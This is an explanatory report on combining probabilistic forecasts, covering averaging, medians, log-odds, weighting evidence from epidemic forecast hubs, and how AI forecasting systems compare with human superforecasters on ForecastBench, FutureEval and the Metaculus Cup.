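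The identity also holds for a weighted mean if both averages use the same weights. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives a line-by-line proof. Under the log score, the mean forecast still can't do worse than the teams' average score, but the gain no longer equals the spread. In the example, the teams' average log score is 0.742 and the mean's is 0.568. Disagreement is harder to measure for scores other than squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) describes the mean under squared error as the only known case where the problem might count as solved.

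In the example, the mean beats the average team but loses to Teams A and B. If the event doesn't happen, the mean loses to Team C. On a yes-or-no question, at least one team always does at least as well as the mean. The outcome is 0 or 1, so no forecast can lie beyond it, and the mean can't be closer to it than the closest team's forecast.

The mean forecast can beat every team only over a series of questions, when different teams do best on different ones. Suppose two events both happen. Team D gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and Team E gave them 0.4 and 0.9. Each team has an average Brier score of 0.185, while the mean forecast, 0.65 both times, scores 0.1225. In general, the mean forecast beats the best team if the average spread is larger than the gap between the teams' average score and the best team's score. This is most likely when the teams are about equally good and often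 disagree.

An organiser could instead rely on one team. If the errors in the three-team example were typical, picking a team at random would give an expected error of 0.270. To do better than the mean forecast, the organiser would have to pick Team A at least 55 per cent of the time, assuming the other picks were split evenly between B and C. The case for the mean therefore depends on how hard it is to identify the best team in advance.

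### Other ways to combine

The mean is only one way to combine forecasts. The table shows what five methods would give for the three teams' forecasts. The last column shows the result if Team A had forecast 0.99 instead of 0.9.

| Method | Ensemble | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Ensemble if A says 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.567 | 0.188 | 0.321 | 0.597 |
| Median | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.600 |
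| Mean of log-odds | 0.600 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.769 |
| Mean of log-odds, pushed outwards | 0.669 | 0.110 | 0.447 | 0.890 |
| Weighted mean (weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.670 | 0.109 | 0.449 | 0.715 |

The median is unaffected by how far away the outlying forecasts are, so it helps when a team might make a gross error, such as misplacing a decimal point. Unlike the mean, however, it can have a larger squared error than its members do on average. If the forecasts are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 and the event happens, the median's squared error is 0.64, while the members' average is 0.43.

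Averaging log-odds gives extreme forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 per cent and grows without limit in either direction as p approaches 0 or 1. The organiser averages the teams' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. This helps if teams that say 99 per cent usually have good reason to, but is dangerous otherwise, because a single forecast of exactly zero would make the combined forecast zero.

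The organiser can then push the result towards 0 or 1 by multiplying the average log-odds by a number d greater than 1:

log-odds of the ensemble = d × average log-odds of the teams

This can be sensible because each team may know something the others don't. Suppose three teams start from 50 per cent, and each finds a piece of evidence that raises its forecast to 70. If the three pieces are independent, someone who had all of them should forecast 93 per cent, which is what d = 3 gives. If all three teams found the same evidence, the right forecast is still 70 per cent, which corresponds to d = 1. The correct value of d therefore depends on how much information the teams share, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone.

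Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested several of these methods on an AI forecasting system that they built for the investment firm Bridgewater. They ran the system ten times on each question and combined the results:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest forecasts | 0.1142 |
| Mean of log-odds, pushed outwards with d = √3 | 0.1085 |

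Using the mean or the median made little difference, but moving the combined forecast further from 50 per cent helped more than averaging had. Alur and colleagues think this is because language models give forecasts that are too close to 50 per cent. They set the strength of the adjustment to √3, a value from earlier theoretical work, and did not tune it to these questions. The adjustment makes the forecast worse whenever the ensemble is on the wrong side of 50 per cent. The gain from averaging came from smoothing out random differences between runs of one system, so it doesn't show how much separate teams would gain by combining their forecasts.

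Alur and colleagues also asked a language model to read the ten forecasts and choose the best. Its choices scored 0.1191, worse than the plain mean. A version that searched for facts to settle the disagreements scored 0.1125, slightly better than the mean.

In a comparison of teams forecasting AI, the median of their forecasts seems a safe default. An organiser should move it closer to 0% or 100% only if past combined forecasts have been underconfident.

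### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides a large test of an ensemble against its members. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 28 models, including the Hub's own ensemble and baseline, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. Teams forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, for the states and the whole country, and submitted 23 quantiles for each forecast. The ensemble at first took the mean of the teams' values at each quantile, then switched to the median in July 2020. The baseline repeated the latest week's deaths and based its range on past weekly changes.

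Cramer and colleagues divided each model's weighted interval score (WIS) by the baseline's, after adjusting for the difficulty of each model's forecasts. Lower scores are better, and the baseline scores 1. The ensemble scored 0.61, the best single models scored 0.63 and 0.64, and nine other models did no better than the baseline.

The ensemble beat the best single model, but only by about 3 per cent. That margin is too small to be sure of, especially since the models' errors were correlated across weeks and places, which Cramer and colleagues say makes rigorous comparison difficult. The ensemble's greater advantage was consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, and it ranked in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts. But it produced the most accurate forecast less often than any other model.

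This roughly matches the identity, although the identity doesn't strictly apply to medians or the WIS. An average is rarely the closest forecast, but it avoids the worst errors. Different models were also the most accurate in different phases of the pandemic, so a health official who chose the early leader could have been relying on a less accurate model later.

An ensemble doesn't need many members. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) scored different combinations of models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using a year of forecasts for five countries. Ensembles of four models achieved most of the improvement, and larger ones were more consistent but only slightly more accurate on average. They recommend the unweighted median of about four to six models. This is encouraging for AI forecasting, where a comparison might attract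 only a handful of teams.

### Do weights from past scores help?

It seems obvious that better teams should count for more. For two teams with independent, unbiased errors on a numerical question, the best weights are inversely proportional to their mean squared errors. Suppose Team A's mean squared error is 3 and Team B's is 4. The best weights are then 4/7 for A and 3/7 for B:

| Weights | Expected squared error of the ensemble |
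|---|---|
| Best weights | 1.71 |
| Equal weights | 1.75 |
| Best weights given to the wrong teams | 1.86 |

Correct weights improve the combined forecast by 2 per cent over equal weights, but if the organiser misjudges which team is better, the forecast gets 6 per cent worse. Unequal weights are worthwhile only when the teams differ a lot or the organiser has plenty of evidence about them.

The best weights also depend on how similar the teams' forecasts are. Krogh and Vedelsby note that a member of an ensemble can be so inaccurate, or so closely correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero. For ten teams, an organiser would have to estimate ten error sizes and 45 correlations, and a contest of 60 questions provides too little data to do that reliably.

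Influenza forecasts give a good idea of how weights perform in practice. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, used three seasons of hospital admission forecasts that about 30 teams had sent to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Each model's weight depended on its WIS relative to the baseline over the previous two, four or six weeks:

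weight of model i = exp(−θ × relative WISᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(−θ × relative WIS) over all models

When θ is zero, every model gets the same weight. With θ = 2, two models with relative scores of 0.8 and 1.2 get weights of 69 and 31 per cent. With θ = 5, they get 88 and 12 per cent. Frutos and colleagues chose the θ that would have worked best in the preceding weeks, and limited each model's weight to 30 per cent.

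They tried weighted means and weighted medians with each of the three periods, which gave six weighted ensembles per season. The table gives the best and worst for the national forecasts. The unweighted median scores 1, and lower is better:

| Season | Best weighted ensemble | Worst weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 0.97 (median, 4 or 6 weeks) | 3.59 (mean, 6 weeks) |
| 2023–24 | 0.91 (median, 6 weeks) | 1.11 (median, 4 weeks) |
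| 2024–25 | 0.80 (mean, 2 weeks) | 1.08 (median, 6 weeks) |

In every season, at least one weighted ensemble beat the unweighted median, but an organiser would have had to choose it beforehand. The six-week median was the best choice in 2023–24 and the worst a year later. All three weighted means did worse than the baseline in 2022–23. Weighting was less risky for the state forecasts, where the six ensembles scored between 0.87 and 1.04. Frutos and colleagues still prefer the unweighted median until one method proves consistently better.

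The US COVID-19 forecasts also gave mixed results. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022), weighted ensembles did better than unweighted ones while the researchers were developing them. On later forecasts, the weighted ensembles predicted deaths better than the unweighted ones but cases worse. Frutos and colleagues explain that weighting worked where the models' accuracy was good and stable, as it was for deaths, but failed where accuracy changed from week to week.

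Becker and colleagues also found no consistent improvement from dropping the weaker models and keeping only the three, five, eight or ten with the best scores over the previous four weeks. Some small ensembles did beat the full one in hindsight, but they could not be identified from recent scores. Equal weights often do as well as, or better than, weights that should be optimal in theory, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. A common explanation is that the theoretically better weights have to be estimated from limited data and so contain a lot of error.

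Weighting forecasts in a combination can work when there is enough data. In the M4 competition of 2018, entrants forecast 100,000 time series, many of them from business and economics. By the organisers' count, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations. The runner-up was a combination whose weights came from a machine-learning program, which could learn from all those series. But a good enough single method can beat a plain average. The winner, a hybrid of a statistical method and a neural network, beat the organisers' simple combination by nearly 10 per cent.

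An annual AI comparison would be much closer to the influenza case than to M4, but with the disadvantage that results would arrive yearly instead of weekly. Even with weekly results, Frutos and colleagues had to start again each season because the models had changed. The first year of an AI comparison could supply weights only for the second, when many of the teams might be using new tools. Weights that work well for capability questions might also be wrong for incidents. Until several years of results exist, the organiser should weight the teams equally and announce the rule for combining forecasts before they arrive.

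### Evidence from forecasts of AI and by AI

According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of participants' forecasts in the 2022 persuasion tournament was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. If individual scores were normally distributed, the median would rank around the 84th percentile, so about one participant in six would have done better. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extending the trend. An ensemble should therefore be scored against simple baselines as well as its members.

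Alur and colleagues provide a direct test of combining two good but different sources. They blended their AI system's forecasts with prediction-market prices, using weights that minimised the Brier score, and tested the blend on questions left out of the fitting:

| Set of questions | AI system | Market price | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own set of 1,610 market questions | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
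| Market questions from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |

On the first set of questions, the system was less accurate than the market, but combining their forecasts still improved on the market's alone. On the second set, the system was so much more accurate than the market that the combined forecast was worse than the system's own. Whether a combined forecast beats the best single one can therefore depend on the questions, even when the sources are the same. The estimated weights were imprecise. The system's weight on the ForecastBench questions was 87 per cent, with a confidence interval from 42 to 100.

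Aitchison and colleagues asked which AI models an organiser should combine when it can collect only five forecasts per question. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, such as whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares to the public. The five candidates were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b given extra training in forecasting. The researchers scored all 101 possible mixes with at most three forecasts from any one model.

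The best mix combined two forecasts from the specially trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and used none from Kimi. The researchers then removed each model in turn and found the best mix without it. Removing Grok lowered the Metaculus baseline score the most, by about 1.7 points. Removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6 points, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1.

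Grok ranked only third on its own but was the hardest to replace, apparently because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5's and Gemini's forecasts were so similar that either model could largely replace the other. This fits the identity, in which a member improves the combined forecast by being accurate or by differing from the other members.

Some of the best mix's lead in this study is probably luck, because the researchers chose it from 101 mixes using the same questions they scored it on. They give no confidence intervals to show how much. They also work for Mantic, which builds AI forecasters, so they have a commercial interest in showing that a well-chosen mix beats any single model a customer could use. A fairer test would use one set of questions to choose the mix and another to score it.

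Becker and colleagues found no such benefit from variety. Ensembles that combined different types of epidemic model did not clearly outperform those of a single type, and neither did ensembles whose members' forecasts were further apart. They caution that their pool contained no near-identical models, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini are almost that similar.

The two findings are compatible, because disagreement helps only if it doesn't make the individual forecasts too much less accurate. Suppose two teams both give an event 0.7 and it happens, so the ensemble's error is 0.09. If the second team instead gives 0.3, the spread rises from 0 to 0.04, but the teams' average error rises from 0.09 to 0.29, so the ensemble's error rises to 0.25. An organiser who recruits a team just because it disagrees with the others may make the ensemble worse.

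### When all the teams make the same mistake

Averaging removes only the errors that differ between teams. Suppose n teams have the same mean squared error, s, and any two teams' errors have a correlation of r. The expected squared error of their mean is:

s × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

If the teams' errors are unrelated, averaging ten forecasts reduces the expected squared error to a tenth of a single team's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, it falls only to 55 per cent. Two teams with unrelated errors would reach 50 per cent, and no number of teams with correlated errors at that level could go below it. Ten teams that all extend the same chart of benchmark scores may therefore forecast little better than one.

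Averaging two forecasts cancels their errors only when the result falls between them. The AI Digest survey and the statistical forecast by Pimpale and colleagues covered three of the same benchmarks for 2025, and all three results fell outside the range between the two forecasts. On Cybench, the forecasts missed by 20 and 16 points, so their average missed by 18. On RE-Bench, the survey predicted 1.1 and the statistical forecast was 0.73, so their average of 0.92 was much further from the result of 1.13 than the survey's forecast alone.

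The persuasion tournament had a similar problem. On the Mathematical Olympiad question, superforecasters and experts both gave the actual outcome less than 9 per cent, so no weighted average of the two could have exceeded that. Moving the combined forecast further from 50 per cent would have made it less accurate. With d = √3, even the experts' 8.6 per cent would have fallen to 1.6 per cent.

The COVID-19 models also tended to err in the same direction. Cramer and colleagues found that both the individual models and the ensemble generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80 per cent of the time. An AI ensemble could fail in the same way when a new training method suddenly speeds up progress, which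 is when people would most want a warning.

### When the teams describe different futures

A mean can also fail because the teams are answering different questions. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but Cramer and colleagues report that most models assumed a particular course of events. Seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period. The same problem arises in forecasting AI incidents. Of the three deepfake models, one assumed that a surge would level off, one that it would continue and one that it would fade.

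Suppose one team expects a strict new law and forecasts 100 incidents next year, with a 90 per cent interval from 80 to 120. Another team expects no law and forecasts 300, with an interval from 280 to 320. If the organiser averages their quantiles, the combined forecast is 200 incidents, with an interval from 180 to 220, a range that both teams consider almost impossible.

Averaging the probabilities instead of the quantiles avoids this false precision. Half of the ensemble's probability is then on counts near 100 and half on counts near 300, with a 90 per cent interval from about 84 to 316. This shows the disagreement more accurately, but the mean is still 200, so the organiser should show the two peaks as well as the average.

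It would be better still to separate the two disagreements by asking every team for the probability that the law will pass, the number of incidents they expect if it does and the number if it doesn't. If the ensemble gives the law a 30 per cent chance and forecasts 100 incidents with it and 300 without, the expected number is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 300 = 240. Readers can replace the 30 per cent with their own estimate, and the organiser can later score the forecast of whether the law passes and the incident forecast for whichever outcome occurs.

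### Why agreement can mislead

A large spread reliably indicates that the members' average squared error is large. That average must be at least as large as the spread, because the ensemble's squared error can't be negative. But the organiser can infer very little about accuracy from a small spread. If five teams give an event probabilities of 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, their spread is only 0.0002. If the event happens, their average squared error is 0.8102 and the ensemble's is 0.81. Krogh and Vedelsby make the same point about neural networks, which will agree closely if they all share a strong bias.

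Discussion between rounds can improve the average team's score without improving the ensemble's. Suppose the three teams in the first example talk and all adopt their mean of 0.567. If the event happens, the average team's error falls from 0.270 to 0.188, but the ensemble's error was already 0.188. The organiser could have calculated the same mean without a meeting. To find out whether a discussion brought in new information, the organiser should compare the ensemble's score before and after it, as well as the individual teams' scores.

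Comparing the teams' past errors is the best way to tell whether their agreement means anything. If the teams usually missed in the same direction, ten matching forecasts should count as one or two. Agreement is much stronger evidence when past errors were largely unrelated. Organisers can make this comparison for benchmark scores after a few years of results. There are no past errors to compare for extinction by 2100, so organisers can only check whether the teams' data, methods and assumptions come from common sources.

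## What changes when the competing forecasters are AI systems?

AI systems make blind comparisons much cheaper. Human teams struggle to keep enough people forecasting for a whole season, while a program can answer hundreds of questions in a day and do it again two weeks later. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from the start-up FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But a comparison of AI forecasters can easily fail to be blind, because a system may have learned the answers in training, or fail to be independent, because rival teams' systems may run on the same language model.

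### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench comes close to an ongoing blind comparison of AI forecasters, although its questions cover world events in general. The institute opened it to outside teams in October 2025. Every two weeks it publishes 500 yes-or-no questions, and teams have 24 hours to upload their forecasts to a private folder, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Half are "market questions" from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The institute publishes every forecast a day later, begins resolving the questions after 14 days and admits a system to the main ranking after 50 days.

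The wait prevents some premature conclusions that AI systems have overtaken the superforecasters. A preliminary ranking appears after about ten days, but it covers only dataset questions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, this ranking showed four Google DeepMind systems ahead of the superforecasters in March 2026, but three of them had fallen behind again by April.

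Teams can hide their names from the public. This may encourage cautious companies to enter, but readers can't tell whether two anonymous entries come from the same team. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a report by the institute in which some forecasters objected that multiple attempts give AI an advantage.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that systems from three companies had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. These values mean that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that the accuracy is equal. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.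 It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several language models. Another model then reads their reasoning and sets the final forecast.

The main caveat is that the human forecasts are old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions once, on 21 July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since. The institute adjusts for the questions' difficulty to compare the two groups, but warns that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It also says that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results are more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

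### FutureEval

Metaculus' FutureEval avoids the problem of old human forecasts because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professionals forecast on 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It picked a team of the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, then compared that team with the professionals on the 99.

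The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals in each contest. A negative score means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

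The professionals' lead nearly disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Wilson notes that the further change in summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). Individually, the professionals kept a clearer advantage. Nine of the ten ranked above every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

### The Metaculus Cup, and why the results can all be true

An AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AI systems came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on the system, according to the Hindustan Times. Metaculus describes the Cup as its most popular tournament for humans. Bots can enter but can't win prizes.

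An AI system won the Cup, three companies' systems roughly tied with superforecasters on ForecastBench, and professionals stayed narrowly ahead in FutureEval. One would expect these results if the best AI systems and the best people were about equally accurate and no contest were large enough to show which group was better.

The contests also measure different things. FutureEval compares a team of professionals with a team of bots on questions that people wrote. The Cup ranks individuals, who are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and anyone who comes first out of hundreds has probably been lucky as well as skilful. Preseen, an AI forecasting company, came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in the summer one. The Cup gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which suits a program that can update its forecasts every day. De Neufville,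 who works with Preseen, compares such successes to exhibition matches.

A high rank in the Cup can also reflect how little most entrants take part. One of Metaculus' own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3 per cent. But only 54 entrants had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those, in the bottom half.

ForecastBench compares each AI system with the median of a crowd. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought this was unfair to the AI systems, because a crowd's median usually beats its individual members. The objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which is itself an ensemble.

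### Good Judgment's objections

The strongest criticism of the ForecastBench result comes from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a commercial interest in their staying ahead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. It also argues that some market questions need little judgement, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can help to answer.

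Good Judgment's other objection concerns copying. For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that a system submitting this price unchanged would have scored 70.93 in August 2026, on ForecastBench's scale where 100 is perfect. Of the 273 ranked entries, 204 scored no higher. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 they would get by always answering 50 per cent. For most entries, the market score therefore reflects the price more than the forecaster's ability.

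Copying market prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system drew level with the superforecasters, because the superforecasters saw the prices too. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, and both beat the score for copying. But Dominus tested 527 entries against the newer market price from the day of the deadline and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none that was demonstrably better. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters don't need the correction because other people had already singled them out. That argument is weak in Cassi's case, because the institute had singled it out for its position in the same ranking.

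Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test covered one narrow topic, and the AI system was forecasting decisions that had already been made. Good Judgment says AI has not equalled superforecasters in its client work either, but admits that the sample is small. Its July article also relied on a Metaculus report that professionals were winning "by a large margin". That article came out before Metaculus published the spring results, which Wilson reported in September 2026 in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

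Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls for people and AI systems to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same rules and information. This proposal is sound, whatever Good Judgment's motives. FutureEval meets most of these conditions, but Good Judgment points out that Metaculus' professionals are not its own superforecasters. It also says it has invited the leading AI laboratories to a direct contest and that none has accepted.

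### When the system has already seen the answer

Developers like to test AI forecasters on past questions because they get the results immediately. They can also run a system on the same question repeatedly, whereas a human forecaster would remember the answer. But the answer can reach the system in at least two ways. Its training data may include accounts of the event, or a search may return an article written or updated after the event. Search engines sometimes misdate articles, so a date filter doesn't reliably exclude the later ones.

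Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, a paper cited in a review by Metaculus, measured a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the outcome.

The same review examines several claims that AI had matched top forecasters. In one test on 177 past Metaculus questions, a system had a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. Before a statistical correction, which nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts, the system scored 0.0999. Another researcher informally found that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. A more careful test used AIA Forecaster, built by Alur and colleagues. On two past rounds of ForecastBench it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers acknowledged leaks in 1.65 per cent of the search results. A few leaked answers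 could account for the lead of 0.003. If a leak improved the score on an affected question by 0.2, leaks on 1.5 per cent of the questions would be enough.

Asking about future events is the best way to prevent models from having already seen the answers, and ForecastBench's 24-hour window gives every team nearly the same cutoff date for information. If an organiser has to use past events, the model's training should have ended before they happened, and its searches should be limited to an archive the organiser saved before then. The final test also needs questions that the developers haven't used before.

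An organiser can also look for leaks by comparing a model's accuracy on events before and after the end of its training data. Wu, Lu and colleagues did this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), using questions about thousands of scientific advances. GPT-5.4 correctly answered about 50 per cent of the yes-or-no questions about earlier events and 49 per cent of those about later ones. A model that remembered the earlier results would have shown a much larger drop. But the test can miss leaks through search, because a search can return the answer regardless of when the model was trained.

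### When rival teams use the same model

Even in a contest with live questions, the entrants may share models and news sources. In a Metaculus survey from autumn 2025, 34 of 39 bot makers said they used one of the most advanced language models, which only a few companies make. Of Metaculus' 12 best in-house bots in spring 2026, six ran on OpenAI models and all 12 got their news from one service, AskNews. GreeneiBot2, an outside developer's bot that won the spring tournament, also used AskNews and an OpenAI model.

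Competition pushes teams towards the same choices, since a team that wants to win will usually pick the strongest model. In Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of the spring entrants, bots that used GPT-5.4 for their final forecast tended to score higher (r = 0.42), although the correlation was not significant after correcting for the 33 features tested. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also gave entrants free credits to run the two companies' models. The credits make it cheaper to enter but probably reduce the variety of models in the field.

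Market prices are another shared source. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench correlated above 0.95 with the market price. An organiser therefore can't treat agreement among those entries as 77 separate opinions. The correlation doesn't prove that the systems copied the price, though, because good forecasters working separately could also come close to it.

FutureEval's rule of one prize-eligible bot per user limits duplicate entries from one developer, but it doesn't stop two developers from entering bots that use the same model. An organiser could ask every team to declare its language models, news services and market data, then report results for each model family as well as for each team. Withholding market prices for a random half of the questions would show how much each system depends on them.

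### AI systems forecasting AI

Little is known about how well AI systems forecast AI developments. FutureEval includes questions about AI, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 2026, but Metaculus doesn't appear to have published separate scores for them. Such scores would be very uncertain anyway, because there are only 99 shared questions across 17 subjects.

The few reported cases suggest that AI forecasters, like human ones, underestimate AI progress. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that top forecasters of both kinds have done so every year. His example is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Some of the researchers doubted that forecasting AI poses a special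 problem, because the misses are related and may amount to one large mistake. Others suspected that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar things have happened and adjust only slightly, which works badly when progress speeds up.

The researchers said that telling the system to assume rapid progress doesn't fix the problem, because the system raises its numbers on every question about AI without working out what rapid progress would imply.

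The study by Wu and colleagues offers indirect evidence from other sciences. When GPT-5.4 chose which of four technical approaches would produce an advance, it was right 79 per cent of the time. When it predicted whether a particular advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49 per cent of the time. Always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Its predicted dates were 9.5 months too late on average. But the date questions covered only advances that had appeared by March 2026. A sensible forecaster would have allowed for some of them to take much longer, and so would also have been late on average. The main tests also used plain models without web search, which are weaker forecasters than the systems at the top of ForecastBench. The results are therefore a reason to test those systems on AI questions, but don't show that they would fail.

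Long-range forecasts have even less support. Autocast, a Metaculus tool, will answer almost any question. In *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, Hanania describes a livestream in which he and Metaculus' product director asked it whether AI will kill 80 per cent of humanity by 2100. A system's record on four-month questions is almost no help in deciding whether to trust its answer to that one.

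### "If X, then how likely is Y?"

Policymakers often want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious incident if a new AI law passes. An Astral Codex Ten post reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The researchers thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They were preparing a new test and would not guess how the systems compared with an ordinary intelligent person.

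Even a perfect conditional forecast may not answer the question a policymaker has in mind. Suppose half of all years are bad ones for AI safety. Parliament passes a strict law in 80 per cent of bad years and 20 per cent of good ones. A serious incident follows 60 per cent of bad years and 20 per cent of good ones, and the law makes no difference. The correct forecasts are then:

chance of an incident if the law passes = 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

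chance if it doesn't = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

The law seems to almost double the risk, although it has no effect. The forecasts differ only because bad years lead to both laws and incidents. To find the law's effect, the forecaster has to compare bad years with bad years and good years with good years. Ten such background conditions, each either present or absent, give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people to forecast but feasible for a program. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has shown how well it works.

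The law either passes or doesn't, so outcomes can't directly show whether a forecast of its effect was right. The institute's researchers therefore use Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can load a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. They can then measure the true effect of the change and compare it with the AI system's forecast. It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting a game carries over to legislation.

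### A laboratory's system forecasting its own industry

Google DeepMind and xAI enter systems in ForecastBench and also build the kind of AI whose progress and risks others want to forecast. This dual role hardly matters on most of the benchmark's questions. But when a question is about a company's own next model, the company may already know the answer and can change it by delaying the release. It also has a financial interest in forecasting rapid progress to attract investors, or low risk to reassure regulators. None of the published results shows that a laboratory has biased its system's forecasts, but outsiders would find it hard to tell deliberate bias from honest error, especially on questions about 2050 or 2100 that nobody can score.

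A start-up's forecaster still has a conflict of interest if it runs on a laboratory's model, since any bias from the model's training could pass into the forecasts. The rule in the 2027 calendar that employees of AI companies skip questions about their employer's models should therefore also cover AI systems. Systems that merely use a company's model could still answer questions about that company if the organiser reports their forecasts separately and compares them with forecasts from systems built on other companies' models.

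## When can results from different comparisons be set side by side?

A reader can compare two average scores directly only if the forecasters answered the same questions, with the same information, under the same rules. Separate comparisons almost never meet that condition, so the reader has to correct for the differences, and no correction exists for some of them.

### What has to match

| Feature | How a mismatch misleads | What an organiser can do |
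|---|---|---|
| Question | Similar-sounding events can have very different chances | Reuse the exact wording |
| Difficulty | Predictable questions make everyone's average look better | Score both groups against a common reference |
| Time to resolution | Next week is usually easier to forecast than next year | Compare forecasts made equally far ahead |
| Information date | Later forecasters have read more news | Compare the forecasts that stood on one fixed day |
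| Baseline | Beating "no change" may be much easier than beating the trend | Recalculate both results with one baseline |
| Scoring rule | The same forecasts get different numbers and sometimes different ranks | Recalculate from the raw forecasts |
| Who took part | Ranks and peer scores depend on the rivals | Use a reference that doesn't change |
| Missing forecasts | Teams may have skipped what they found hard | Compare shared questions and report the gaps |

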